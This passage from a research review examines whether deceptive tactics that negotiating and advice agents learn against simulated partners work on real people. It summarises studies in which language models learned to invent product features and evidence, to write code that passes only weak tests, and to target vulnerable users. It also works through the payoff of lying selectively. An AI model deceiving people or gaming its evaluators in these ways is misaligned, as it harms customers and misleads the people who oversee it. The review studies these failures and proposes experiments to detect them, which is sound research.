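The stakes in these experiments were low. People in the negotiating contest competed for lottery tickets that could win them a $10 credit, and the donors had £1 to give away. With more money at stake, people would have a stronger reason to check a claim, for example by asking another dealer about the price of a car. They would also lose more by walking away in anger. Higher stakes could therefore make people harder to fool but less inclined to punish an unfair offer, so the results may not apply to something like the sale of a house.

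The type of lie probably matters too. Gratch and colleagues distinguish the fixed-pie lie from claims of strength, such as "I got a much better offer from the last dealer," which they argue can work but often leave the other side feeling abused and less willing to deal again. The fixed-pie lie leaves people thinking they got half. It also concerns a private preference, which no one can look up, whereas a rival offer can in principle be checked. An agent is thus less likely to be punished for lying about its preferences than about its alternatives.

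Both kinds of lie are riskier when an agent deals with the same people repeatedly. Mell and colleagues point out that people who have a choice don't often go back to a negotiator they dislike, so likeability could matter more than points in the long run. That would favour Pinocchio over LyingAgent, but their contest consisted of single meetings, so it could not test this. People may also lie in return. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) found that an agent's strategy could make people more willing to deceive. An agent that relies on its partners' honesty, as LyingAgent did, would then get less reliable information.

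A company's agent also negotiates with many people at once. Gratch and colleagues note that if it tells customers different lies, they can compare notes and discover the deception. The fixed-pie lie is especially vulnerable to this because the agent must claim the same preferences as each partner. It would tell one customer that it cares most about the delivery date and the next that it cares most about the warranty.

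## Does manipulation learned from simulated users work on real ones?

Few researchers have let people bargain with an agent that learned its tactics in simulation. More have trained language models on simulated or modelled people in shopping advice, question answering and social conversation, and some then tested the models on real people. In two of these studies, the models learned to make false claims convincing, and people often believed them. In two others, people were harder to persuade or less impressed than the language model that simulated them. These results only partly apply to bargaining, because an adviser's false claim differs from a negotiator's.

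### A shop assistant that says yes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small models from Meta's Llama family to act as shop assistants. A much larger Llama model played the customer, who chose among three products on each visit and had one absolute requirement, such as a television that could play 3D films. Only the assistant could see the specifications, so the customer had to ask about them. The larger model compared conversations with two shops and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service, and training made the assistant more likely to reply as the assistant in the chosen shop had.

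The assistants learned to claim features that the products lacked or that weren't in the specifications. In one example, two of the three televisions, priced at $1,807 and $1,475, could play 3D films. It was unclear from the specifications whether the third, at $953, could. The trained assistant said that all three could, and the customer bought the cheapest.

Liang and colleagues scored each visit by how well the customer's choice met the requirement. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the $1,807 television would score 0.82. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while this score fell. With one assistant, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71, lower than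 if every customer had bought nothing.

Liang and colleagues trained a second set of assistants in the same way, except that the simulated customer found out whether its purchase met the requirement before rating the service, so a false claim about 3D films no longer improved the rating. They then recruited 200 people from Prolific and assigned half to each kind of assistant. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

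| How the simulated customer judged the service | People's rating before learning the truth | People's rating afterwards | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People evidently believed many of the first assistant's false claims, since on average they did worse than if they had bought nothing. A transfer ratio can't be calculated from this study because nobody shopped with an untrained assistant. Part of the gap between the two assistants may exist because hindsight training made the second one more honest than it was at the start. In simulation, hindsight training raised the purchase score, while the first assistant's training lowered it.

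Training had rewarded customer satisfaction, but people rated the misleading assistant almost the same as the honest one, even before they learned that its claims were false. The assistant had therefore learned to harm its customers without making them more satisfied.

In a separate check, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten pairs of conversations. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its decisions to buy or leave matched people's in 95% of cases. This agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because a person or program that can't see the specifications has little to go on except the assistant's word.

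The experiment also left people few ways to protect themselves. They could ask only about the required feature or the price, and the assistant had generated its replies in advance. They also were not spending their own money. A real shopper could look up the television on the manufacturer's website before paying $953 for it.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Even people who can check a claim may run out of time to do so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Developers rarely ask people to rate every output during this kind of training, and instead use a program that predicts how people would rate it.

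Wen and colleagues tried two such predictors for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they first watched people check programs and found that people usually write two or three simple tests. They therefore used a simple rule as the stand-in, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests available for each problem.

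Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and stand-in | Change in outputs people approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
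| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before, so most of the additional outputs people approved were wrong. With the first stand-in, people did worse than random guessing, as their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%.

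Both question-answering models invented evidence, but people found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, a giveaway that training largely removed.

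The trained model's programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly laid out and the evaluator could easily find the error.

The evaluators wrote their tests during the study, so the model could not have learned them in training, but it had learned what kind of test people tend to write. A rule about two easy tests is a very crude imitation of a person, yet it predicted people's verdicts almost as well as other people did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another). Training with a simulated user can therefore make a model mislead people if the simulated user takes the same shortcut they do, even if it resembles them in hardly any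 other way.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often, so the stand-ins' faults, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the misleading behavior. Chawla and colleagues' experiment with a stubborn bargaining partner also suggests this.

The time limit must have helped the trained models. In the question task, a passage was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models in that task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators with several hours would presumably catch more of the errors.

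### Arguments chosen to persuade a model

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but hid the passages from the judges. In one setting, a language model that had read the story acted as a "consultant" and argued for a single answer, which was wrong about half the time. In another, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

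Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without training the models to persuade. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy picked the one most likely to win over a judge. Lewis and colleagues' planning agent chose its messages in much the same way. When another copy of GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, choosing from more drafts made consultants more persuasive, but mostly when they were defending the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy fell.

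The table shows how often people and a model judge chose the right answer.

| Help available to the judge | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The consultants helped people much more than they helped the model judge, although half of them argued for the wrong answer. Their ability to mislead may have depended partly on quirks of the model judge, but people also did better than the model in all the other conditions, so part of the difference is that people were better judges. The study has no human results for the same consultant with and without the selection of drafts, so it can't show how much of the added persuasiveness carried over to people.

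Other results in the study suggest that a model judge is an unreliable guide to what persuades people. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo system used in chess. Based on the model judges' ratings, a debater built on Claude 2.1 should have beaten one built on GPT-3.5 in about 69% of debates. But when people judged debates by each of these models, the two models' results were very similar. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models "differ in what they are persuaded by".

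Khan and colleagues also identified some of the quirks that an agent could exploit. The model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, and the order of the two answers strongly influenced weaker models. The researchers therefore limited the arguments' length and had the models judge each debate twice, with the order reversed. Without such precautions, an agent in training could raise its score by padding its messages, which would probably be less effective with a person who wants to get on with the negotiation.

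Human judges still chose the wrong answer in 22% of the consultations. The most common reason, which played a part in 74% of these errors, was that the judge couldn't get the consultant to reveal the important evidence. Believing the consultant too readily played a part in only 14%. The judges knew that the consultant might be defending a wrong answer, but they couldn't tell from this what it was leaving out.

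### A rater more generous than people

A model can also misjudge a social conversation. In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), Wang, Yu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on role-played situations, including negotiations such as haggling between a Craigslist buyer and seller. GPT-4 rated each character from 0 to 10 on how well it had achieved its goal, and Mistral-7B learned to imitate the highest-rated dialogues. Some were its own, and others were between copies of GPT-4.

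The trained model then talked to GPT-3.5 in 14 difficult situations. People and GPT-4 separately rated the same 28 conversations for each model.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best dialogues | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's best dialogues | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
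| GPT-4 playing the role itself | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The fully trained model gained 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings, almost catching up with GPT-4 itself. It gained 1.40 points in people's ratings, 57% as much. Because there were so few conversations, this smaller gain falls just short of statistical significance.

GPT-4's ratings were most generous for the models trained on dialogues it had rated highly. If it had mainly favoured text that resembled its own, its ratings of itself should have been the most generous. Training may have reinforced whatever earned a good rating from GPT-4, including features that people don't value.

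Wang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about manipulation, because their model didn't obviously learn any. People judged the trained model more believable than the untrained one and better at maintaining relationships and following social rules. Its rating for financial and material benefits barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.18 on a scale from −5 to 5, so it doesn't seem to have become a much tougher bargainer. The people in this study also only read transcripts, and their judgment that a character achieved its goal with GPT-3.5 doesn't show that the same words would work on a person.

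### Simulated voters, shoppers and vulnerable users

Two other studies report more alarming behaviour, but their results come from simulated people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

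This kind of selective dishonesty could benefit a negotiating agent. In the earlier invented example, honest bargaining earned 5 points, while lying averaged 4.2 when people caught 40% of the lies. Suppose the same 40% of people always catch the lie and the rest never do. An agent that can tell the two groups apart, and lies only to those who will believe it, averages 6.2 points because it gets 7 from each person it lies to and 5 from everyone else. Distrust and lost deals would not discourage the agent, because the people likely to react badly would never hear the lie.

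An agent could learn to target credulous partners only if its simulated partners differed in how credulous they were and showed it in what they wrote. Real people differ too, but it is unclear whether an agent could identify the credulous ones from a few lines about the price of a car. Credulity may be easier to spot in a simulated user, because the model playing the role has instructions to act it out.

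El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the elections, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled, rising by 188.6%. The models did this even when explicitly instructed to remain truthful.

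Disinformation may still be uncommon after tripling if it was rare to begin with. These figures also don't show that deception caused the extra sales or votes, because training may have made the messages more vivid or better aimed at their audience too. The same doubt applies to Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiators. Even the 6.3% gain might disappear with real shoppers, who can look up a product and catch false claims that the simulated audience had no way to check.

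### From advice to bargaining

Advisers and negotiators learn to mislead for much the same reason. Training rewards them for what the other side does before it knows the truth. Bargaining may make the problem worse, because the truth often never comes out. The owner of the television eventually finds out by trying to play a 3D film, but a buyer who pays $1.80 for the kilogram of rice may never learn that the seller would have taken $1.00.

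For this reason, the remedy that worked for the shop assistants would be less effective for negotiators. Even in the shop, it didn't prevent every lie. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said that it was the only suitable option, although one for $770 also had adjustable racks. The simulated customer had learned only about the machine it bought, so its feedback couldn't penalize the assistant for hiding the cheaper one. A seller's reservation price is hidden in the same way, so feedback from a simulated partner that learns only whether the rice is good can't penalize the seller for lying about that price.

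The most obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that people trust an adviser to help them, whereas a buyer knows that the seller wants a higher price. People do become harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, as an earlier section described. But people in two of these experiments also had reason to be suspicious, and many were still misled. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to find mistakes, and Khan and colleagues' judges knew that the consultant might be wrong. Suspicion doesn't seem to be enough without some way to check, and a buyer can rarely check how little the seller would accept.

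A bad offer is also easier to notice than a wrong answer, but how much this helps a buyer depends on what the seller lies about. Suppose the rice is worth $2.00 to the buyer. If she pays $1.80, she gains 20 cents, whatever she believes about the seller's costs. A lie about those costs can raise the price, but she can't end up worse off than with no deal as long as she pays no more than $2.00. If the seller lies about the quality, and the rice is really worth $1.20 to her, she loses 60 cents at a price that looked acceptable.

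The shop assistants lied about the goods, so their results apply most directly when a seller describes an item, for example when a trained agent falsely tells a Craigslist buyer that a used bicycle has new brakes. The results are weaker evidence about lies over a seller's lowest price, such as "I can't go below $1.70", although people can't see the truth in that case either.

A negotiator's lie also usually comes with a demand. A seller who says that he can't go below $1.70 is asking for more money, and the buyer can refuse without deciding whether he is lying. By contrast, when the shop assistant said that all three televisions could play 3D films, it gave the customer more choice and asked for nothing in return. Excessive demands seem to have caused many of the lost deals when people bargained with trained agents, so an agent that lies persuasively could still earn less than an honest one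 if training has also taught it to ask for too much. None of the six studies can show how often this would happen, because none of them tested a model that could lose a deal with a person.

The stand-ins in the advice studies also closely matched people on the decision that mattered. The simulated shopper bought what people bought, and the two-test rule approved the programs that people approved. Simulated bargaining partners often match people poorly on the equivalent decision, whether to accept an offer. A poor match can make the training useless even when the assistant is only meant to help, as happened with Suh and colleagues' writing assistant.

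The models in these human tests are old, and most were small. Current models are more fluent and can be highly persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, so a trained negotiator today would probably lie more convincingly than the shop assistants did. It is less clear that a better model would make fewer excessive demands, since the agent learns how much to ask for from its training partner. If these results are a guide, people will often believe a trained negotiator's false claims about things they can't check, but they may still reject the price it asks for.

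## How can a test tell bargaining skill from an exploited partner?

Only a test with people can show whether a tactic works on people, but cheaper tests can expose some failures first. The simplest is cross-play, which tests an agent against partners it did not train with. Developers can also train the agent with partners that are harder to exploit. Both methods are less effective than they seem when all the simulated partners share the same faults.

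### Reading a cross-play table

*The Negotiation Dialogue Game* (Laroche and Genevay, 2017) trained five agents, each with a different rule-based partner, and then tested each agent with all the partners. The two sides had to agree on an option, such as a time for an appointment. Each option had a random cost for each side, and the agent's reward was the sum of both sides' gains. To imitate a phone call, the agent was made to mishear its partner 30% of the time.

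"Picky" partners accepted only their three or six favourite options and hung up if the agent proposed the same option twice. "Random" partners accepted any proposal with a fixed probability. Partner A was also unclear, so the agent got no hint when it had misheard. In the table, each agent has the same letter as the partner it trained with.

| Partner in the test | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
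|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: picky, 3 options, unclear | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| B: picky, 3 options | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| C: picky, 6 options | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| D: random, accepts 30% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| E: random, accepts 50% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

Agent B scores 1.23 with its own partner and only 0.38 with partner A, but its training is not to blame for the whole drop. Partner A is difficult for everyone, and even the agent that trained with it scores only 0.94. The drop therefore has two parts:

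1.23 − 0.38 = (1.23 − 0.94) + (0.94 − 0.38)

The 0.29 in the first bracket reflects a harder partner. The 0.56 in the second is agent B's loss from having learned to bargain with a different partner. Comparing agents along a row avoids mixing these two effects, since they all face the same partner.

Agent A never trails the agent that trained with a given partner by more than 0.27, while agent D trails by up to 0.73. The partners' rules suggest a reason for these gaps. An agent can keep proposing the same good option to a random partner until it accepts, but a picky partner ends the negotiation the second time it receives that offer. These agents were rewarded for helping both sides, so an agent can learn habits that suit only one partner without being greedy.

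Cross-play can also help predict which agents will do badly with people. Chawla and colleagues ran 388 conversations between each pair of their six DealOrNoDeal agents. The selfish agents trained with softer partners scored extremely low against each other, and people later walked away from them most often. The selfish agent trained with a stubborn partner did well with all the others and lost far fewer deals with people.

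### Faults that every partner shares

Cross-play can't reveal a fault that all the test partners share. In an early example of cross-play, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) trained flight-booking systems with three simulated customers of increasing sophistication (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*). All three customers had learned from the same recordings of people, so they could share faults. The system trained with the simplest customer scored 129.9 with that customer, 20% more than the best system written by hand, but only 62.9 with the most sophisticated one.

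That system often made a remark such as "You're flying to London" and waited for an answer without asking a question. This exploited a quirk in the simplest simulated customer, which usually answered because people in the recordings had replied to messages containing such remarks. The better simulated customers often stayed silent, as a person might.

All three systems also opened by asking for the departure city, destination, date and time at once. Real callers would probably get confused or hang up, but none of the simulated customers did, so switching between them didn't expose the problem. Schatzmann and colleagues found it by comparing the learned systems with hand-written ones, which asked for far less at a time.

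They also ran a test without a simulated customer, checking whether 643 recorded conversations between people and older booking systems went better when those systems happened to behave like the learned one. The correlation was 0.28 for the system trained with the most sophisticated simulated customer and 0.16 for the one trained with the simplest. A developer could similarly check whether insistent sellers got better results in recorded human negotiations. But people may insist mainly when they are already in a strong position, and recordings contain no tactics that people haven't tried.

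Language models may share even more faults, because they learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models also shared high-confidence errors, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

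A simple calculation shows why this weakens a test with a second language model. Suppose a developer thinks a new tactic is equally likely to be a general skill or to exploit a fault in the training partner. A general skill will work on the second model too. An exploit will work only if the second model has the same fault, which has probability *s*. If the tactic works, the chance that it is a general skill rises from 50% to

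1 / (1 + *s*)

If *s* is 0.1, this is 91%, so the test is informative, but it falls to 63% if *s* is 0.6. Kim and colleagues' 60% is not an estimate of *s*, because they studied exam questions and job applications, not bargaining. But language models tend to share the fault of agreeing more readily than people do, so the trained buyer's success with a GPT-5.4 seller is weak evidence about human sellers.

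A failed test can be more informative. Tabacof and Joglekar's stubborn seller gained nothing with Claude Sonnet 5, so its tactic clearly does not work on everyone. A developer can make a successful test more convincing by using a different kind of partner, such as a rule-based one that leaves after repeated demands, because it is less likely to share a language model's faults.

### Training with several partners

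Training an agent with several partners seems an obvious way to keep it from exploiting one partner's faults. A tactic that depends on one partner's quirk then earns less reward on average than a tactic that works on all of them.

The results so far are discouraging. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to phone potential car buyers in China and ask to add them as contacts on WeChat, a messaging app. Before this training, the model had already learned to imitate about 50,000 recorded sales calls. In the tests, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, and each agent called every customer three times. The success rates in the table are calculated from the published shares of customers who agreed at least once, at least twice and all three times. The hallucination rate measures claims by the agent that didn't match its information about the customer.

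| Partner during reinforcement learning | Successful calls | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| A fixed imitation partner | 42.9% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.9% | 9.9% |
| Three language models, chosen at random | 31.5% | 8.5% |
| A customer that was also learning | 58.9% | 8.5% |

Training with three language models as partners, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, was hardly better than no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from the other two models interfered with what it learned from DeepSeek. The result comes from only one group of partners in one task, so it doesn't show that variety is harmful in general. The three models may also have had similar faults, in which case the agent had to adapt to several partners without much of the benefit of variety.

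Even a good mixture of partners can't produce an agent that is ideal for everyone. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that no single strategy in its bargaining games is the best response to every possible opponent. For example, one seller may give in only to a buyer who insists, and another only to one who compromises. When the researchers gave language models seven sets of instructions, such as to be cunning, desperate or fair, no set did best against all the others.

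An agent would therefore need to work out what kind of partner it has and adjust. Chawla and colleagues tried to train such an agent, but training became unstable when they didn't keep the partner fixed. They suggest that DealOrNoDeal conversations are too short to reveal much about the other player.

### Partners that learn too

A partner that keeps learning can stop giving in to a tactic that has worked on it. Wang and colleagues trained the sales agent and the customer together, as separate models in the same conversations. Each had its own reward and learned only from its own words. The sales agent was rewarded mainly for getting the contact, and the customer for behaving realistically and making sensible decisions.

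This agent had the highest success rate in the table, but joint training was fragile. Wang and colleagues had to update the customer half as often as the sales agent and sometimes pair each side with an older version of the other. When they left out both measures, the sales agent's messages became repetitive templates after about 25 updates. When they gave the two sides a shared reward in another experiment, the models developed habits that raised this reward without producing real sales, and the share of customers who agreed at least once fell from 89.6% to 38.0%.

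Wang and colleagues also tested joint training in DealOrNoDeal. The table includes GLM-5.2, a language model that none of the agents had trained with. Points are the agreement rate times the agent's average score per deal.

| Agent | Agreement with training partner | Agreement with GLM-5.2 | Agreement with its own copy | Points with training partner | Points with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
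| Trained with a fixed Qwen model | 89.7% | 79.4% | 56.3% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Jointly trained, first agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 71.9% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Jointly trained, second agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 70.6% | 7.9 | 6.3 |

The agent trained with the Qwen model seems to have learned to exploit its partner, since its score fell by more than half when it met GLM-5.2. The agent trained with DeepSeek did about equally well with DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count its low agreement rate with a copy of itself as evidence that it had relied on its partner's habits. This is doubtful, because two hard bargainers can fail to agree even if neither relies on the other's habits. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no such training, agreed with a copy of itself only 75.3% of the time.

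Joint training also left the sales agent less truthful than it was before reinforcement learning. Its hallucination rate rose from 2.5% to 8.5%, and from 10.3% to 28.6% with a smaller model. The customer was rewarded for realism, as judged by a language model, so its training did not specifically encourage it to catch false claims. Wang and colleagues did not test any of these agents with people.

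*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested one version of this idea with people. This brings the number of studies in which people bargained with agents trained in simulation to six, not five as stated earlier. It is the only one of the six that used a large language model, GPT-3.5, which is now old. In each round, the model played DealOrNoDeal against a copy of itself 500 times, then learned to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores. Training lasted up to ten rounds.

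Training raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.4 to 5.8 points with its copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people, a transfer ratio of 0.76. This is far higher than the ratios in Lewis and colleagues' experiments, but the baseline was very low. Before training, GPT-3.5 often broke the rules or made up items, and it reached a valid agreement in only 13.3% of games with people. Training raised this to 76.5%. Dividing the average scores with people by these rates gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after, so almost all of the improvement with people came from completing more deals. Liao and colleagues also conclude that the model learned to follow the rules better but does not seem to have learned negotiation tactics.

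They also trained a version whose reward was its own points minus its partner's. It became better at reaching agreements with its copy but not with GPT-4, and in early trials with people it routinely failed to reach one. Agents that learn together can therefore still develop habits that don't work on anyone else, especially when neither is rewarded for helping the other.

### Staying close to human play

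Another approach is to limit how far the agent and its training partners can depart from human behaviour. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this to *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe but need each other's help to win. In this version, players could not exchange messages, so they had to show their intentions through their moves.

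Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human players. During later training, each simulated player tried to maximize

expected score − *λ* × distance from human play

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If people choose a move with probability τ and its expected score is *Q*, the player chooses it with a probability proportional to

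τ × exp(*Q*/*λ*)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B scores 0.1 more. With *λ* = 1, the player chooses B 11% of the time, much as people do. With *λ* = 0.1, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with *λ* = 0.01, it almost always does. The larger *λ* is, the bigger the advantage needed for the player to depart from human habits.

The agent, Diplodocus, trained with players that had different values of *λ*, then used a very small value for its own moves. So its training partners had human habits but avoided the worst blunders of a pure imitation model. Imitation partners in bargaining also make blunders.

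Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score 14.3%. The margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Average score against other programs | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, closer to human play | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus, further from human play | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
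| Best response to the imitation model | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

Both Diplodocus agents clearly did better with people than the agent that had learned only from playing itself. Their lead over the agent trained as a best response to the imitation model is small enough to be due to chance. That agent's good score shows that training against an imitation partner doesn't always produce an agent that does poorly with people. It might have done worse in a game with conversation, where it could have learned to say things that sway only a model.

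In negotiation, developers mostly use the distance penalty to keep an agent's language coherent. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, for instance, the penalty kept the agent close to its starting model while it trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. The penalty can prevent garbled messages, but it doesn't make GPT-4.1 react more like a person. Even a penalty for straying from human behaviour would not prevent all deception, because people also bluff.

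### An experiment with people

A good experiment would test the same language model before and after training, with each version negotiating with both people and the simulated training partner. All four combinations would use the same cases, with the same goods and private limits, so that differences between cases would not affect the transfer ratio. The researchers would assign people to the two versions at random, without telling them which one they had.

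People in the test should earn money in proportion to their gains, as in Liao and colleagues' study, because otherwise they would lose nothing by walking away. Some cases should have no price that suits both sides, to check that the trained agent hasn't simply learned to get a deal at any price.

Researchers should report the agreement rate separately from the average price, along with an overall average that counts walk-aways as zero. They should also check every claim the agent makes about its limits, preferences or alternatives against its private instructions. Human raters could do this without seeing the offers, so that they don't mistake a high price for a lie.

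To find out whether people believed the claims, the researchers could ask them afterwards to estimate the worst price the agent would have accepted, and pay a bonus for accurate estimates. A third group would receive the trained agent's offers with neutral messages. If this group got the same prices as people who saw the agent's own messages, the agent's words probably made little difference to the price.

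| Price with people after training | Walk-aways | People's estimate of the agent's limit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better for the agent | No change | Accurate | Hard bargaining |
| Better for the agent | No change | Close to the agent's false claim | Successful misrepresentation |
| No change | No change | Either | A tactic that works only on the simulated partner |
| Better or no change | More | Accurate | Demands that people refuse, or distrust |

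A survey question about honesty could help separate the two explanations in the last row, and so could a second negotiation a week later. Before the second negotiation, the researchers would tell half of the people the agent's real limit in the first one. If these people then bargained harder or refused to deal, but only when the agent had lied, they would be punishing the lie and not just the price.

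### How many people it would take

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (variance in group 1 + variance in group 2) / gap²

For walk-aways, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of negotiations that fail. In Chawla and colleagues' study, about 5% of people walked away from a fair agent and 20% from a selfish one that had trained with the same partner. To detect a gap of that size, the formula gives

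7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.15² ≈ 72

so about 75 people per group would be enough.

Comparing average scores requires many more people, because scores vary so much from one negotiation to the next. The same two agents' average scores differed by about 0.4 points, with standard deviations of about 2.9 and 3.8. The table uses these figures for differences in points.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
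|---|---|
| Walk-aways of 5% and 20% | About 75 |
| Walk-aways of 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 1 point in the average score | About 180 |
| 0.4 points in the average score | About 1,100 |

Chawla and colleagues tested each agent with roughly 100 people. That was enough to reliably detect a difference in how often people walked away, but not a difference of less than about 1.3 points in the agents' scores. Showing that a tactic has no effect on people therefore takes a larger experiment than showing that it drives many of them away.

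Using the same cases for each version of the agent would reduce the number of participants needed. For example, if differences between cases accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, each group would need about 790 people instead of 1,100. Letting each person negotiate many times would also reduce the number, but people would get to know the agent, and their later negotiations would no longer show how strangers react to it.

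The cost would be modest. Liao and colleagues paid $1.00 for taking part, 10 cents per game and 20 cents per point, so someone who played once and scored 5 points would earn $2.10. At these rates, three groups of 1,100 people who each negotiated twice would cost about $14,000, not counting the recruitment platform's fees and the bonuses for accurate estimates.
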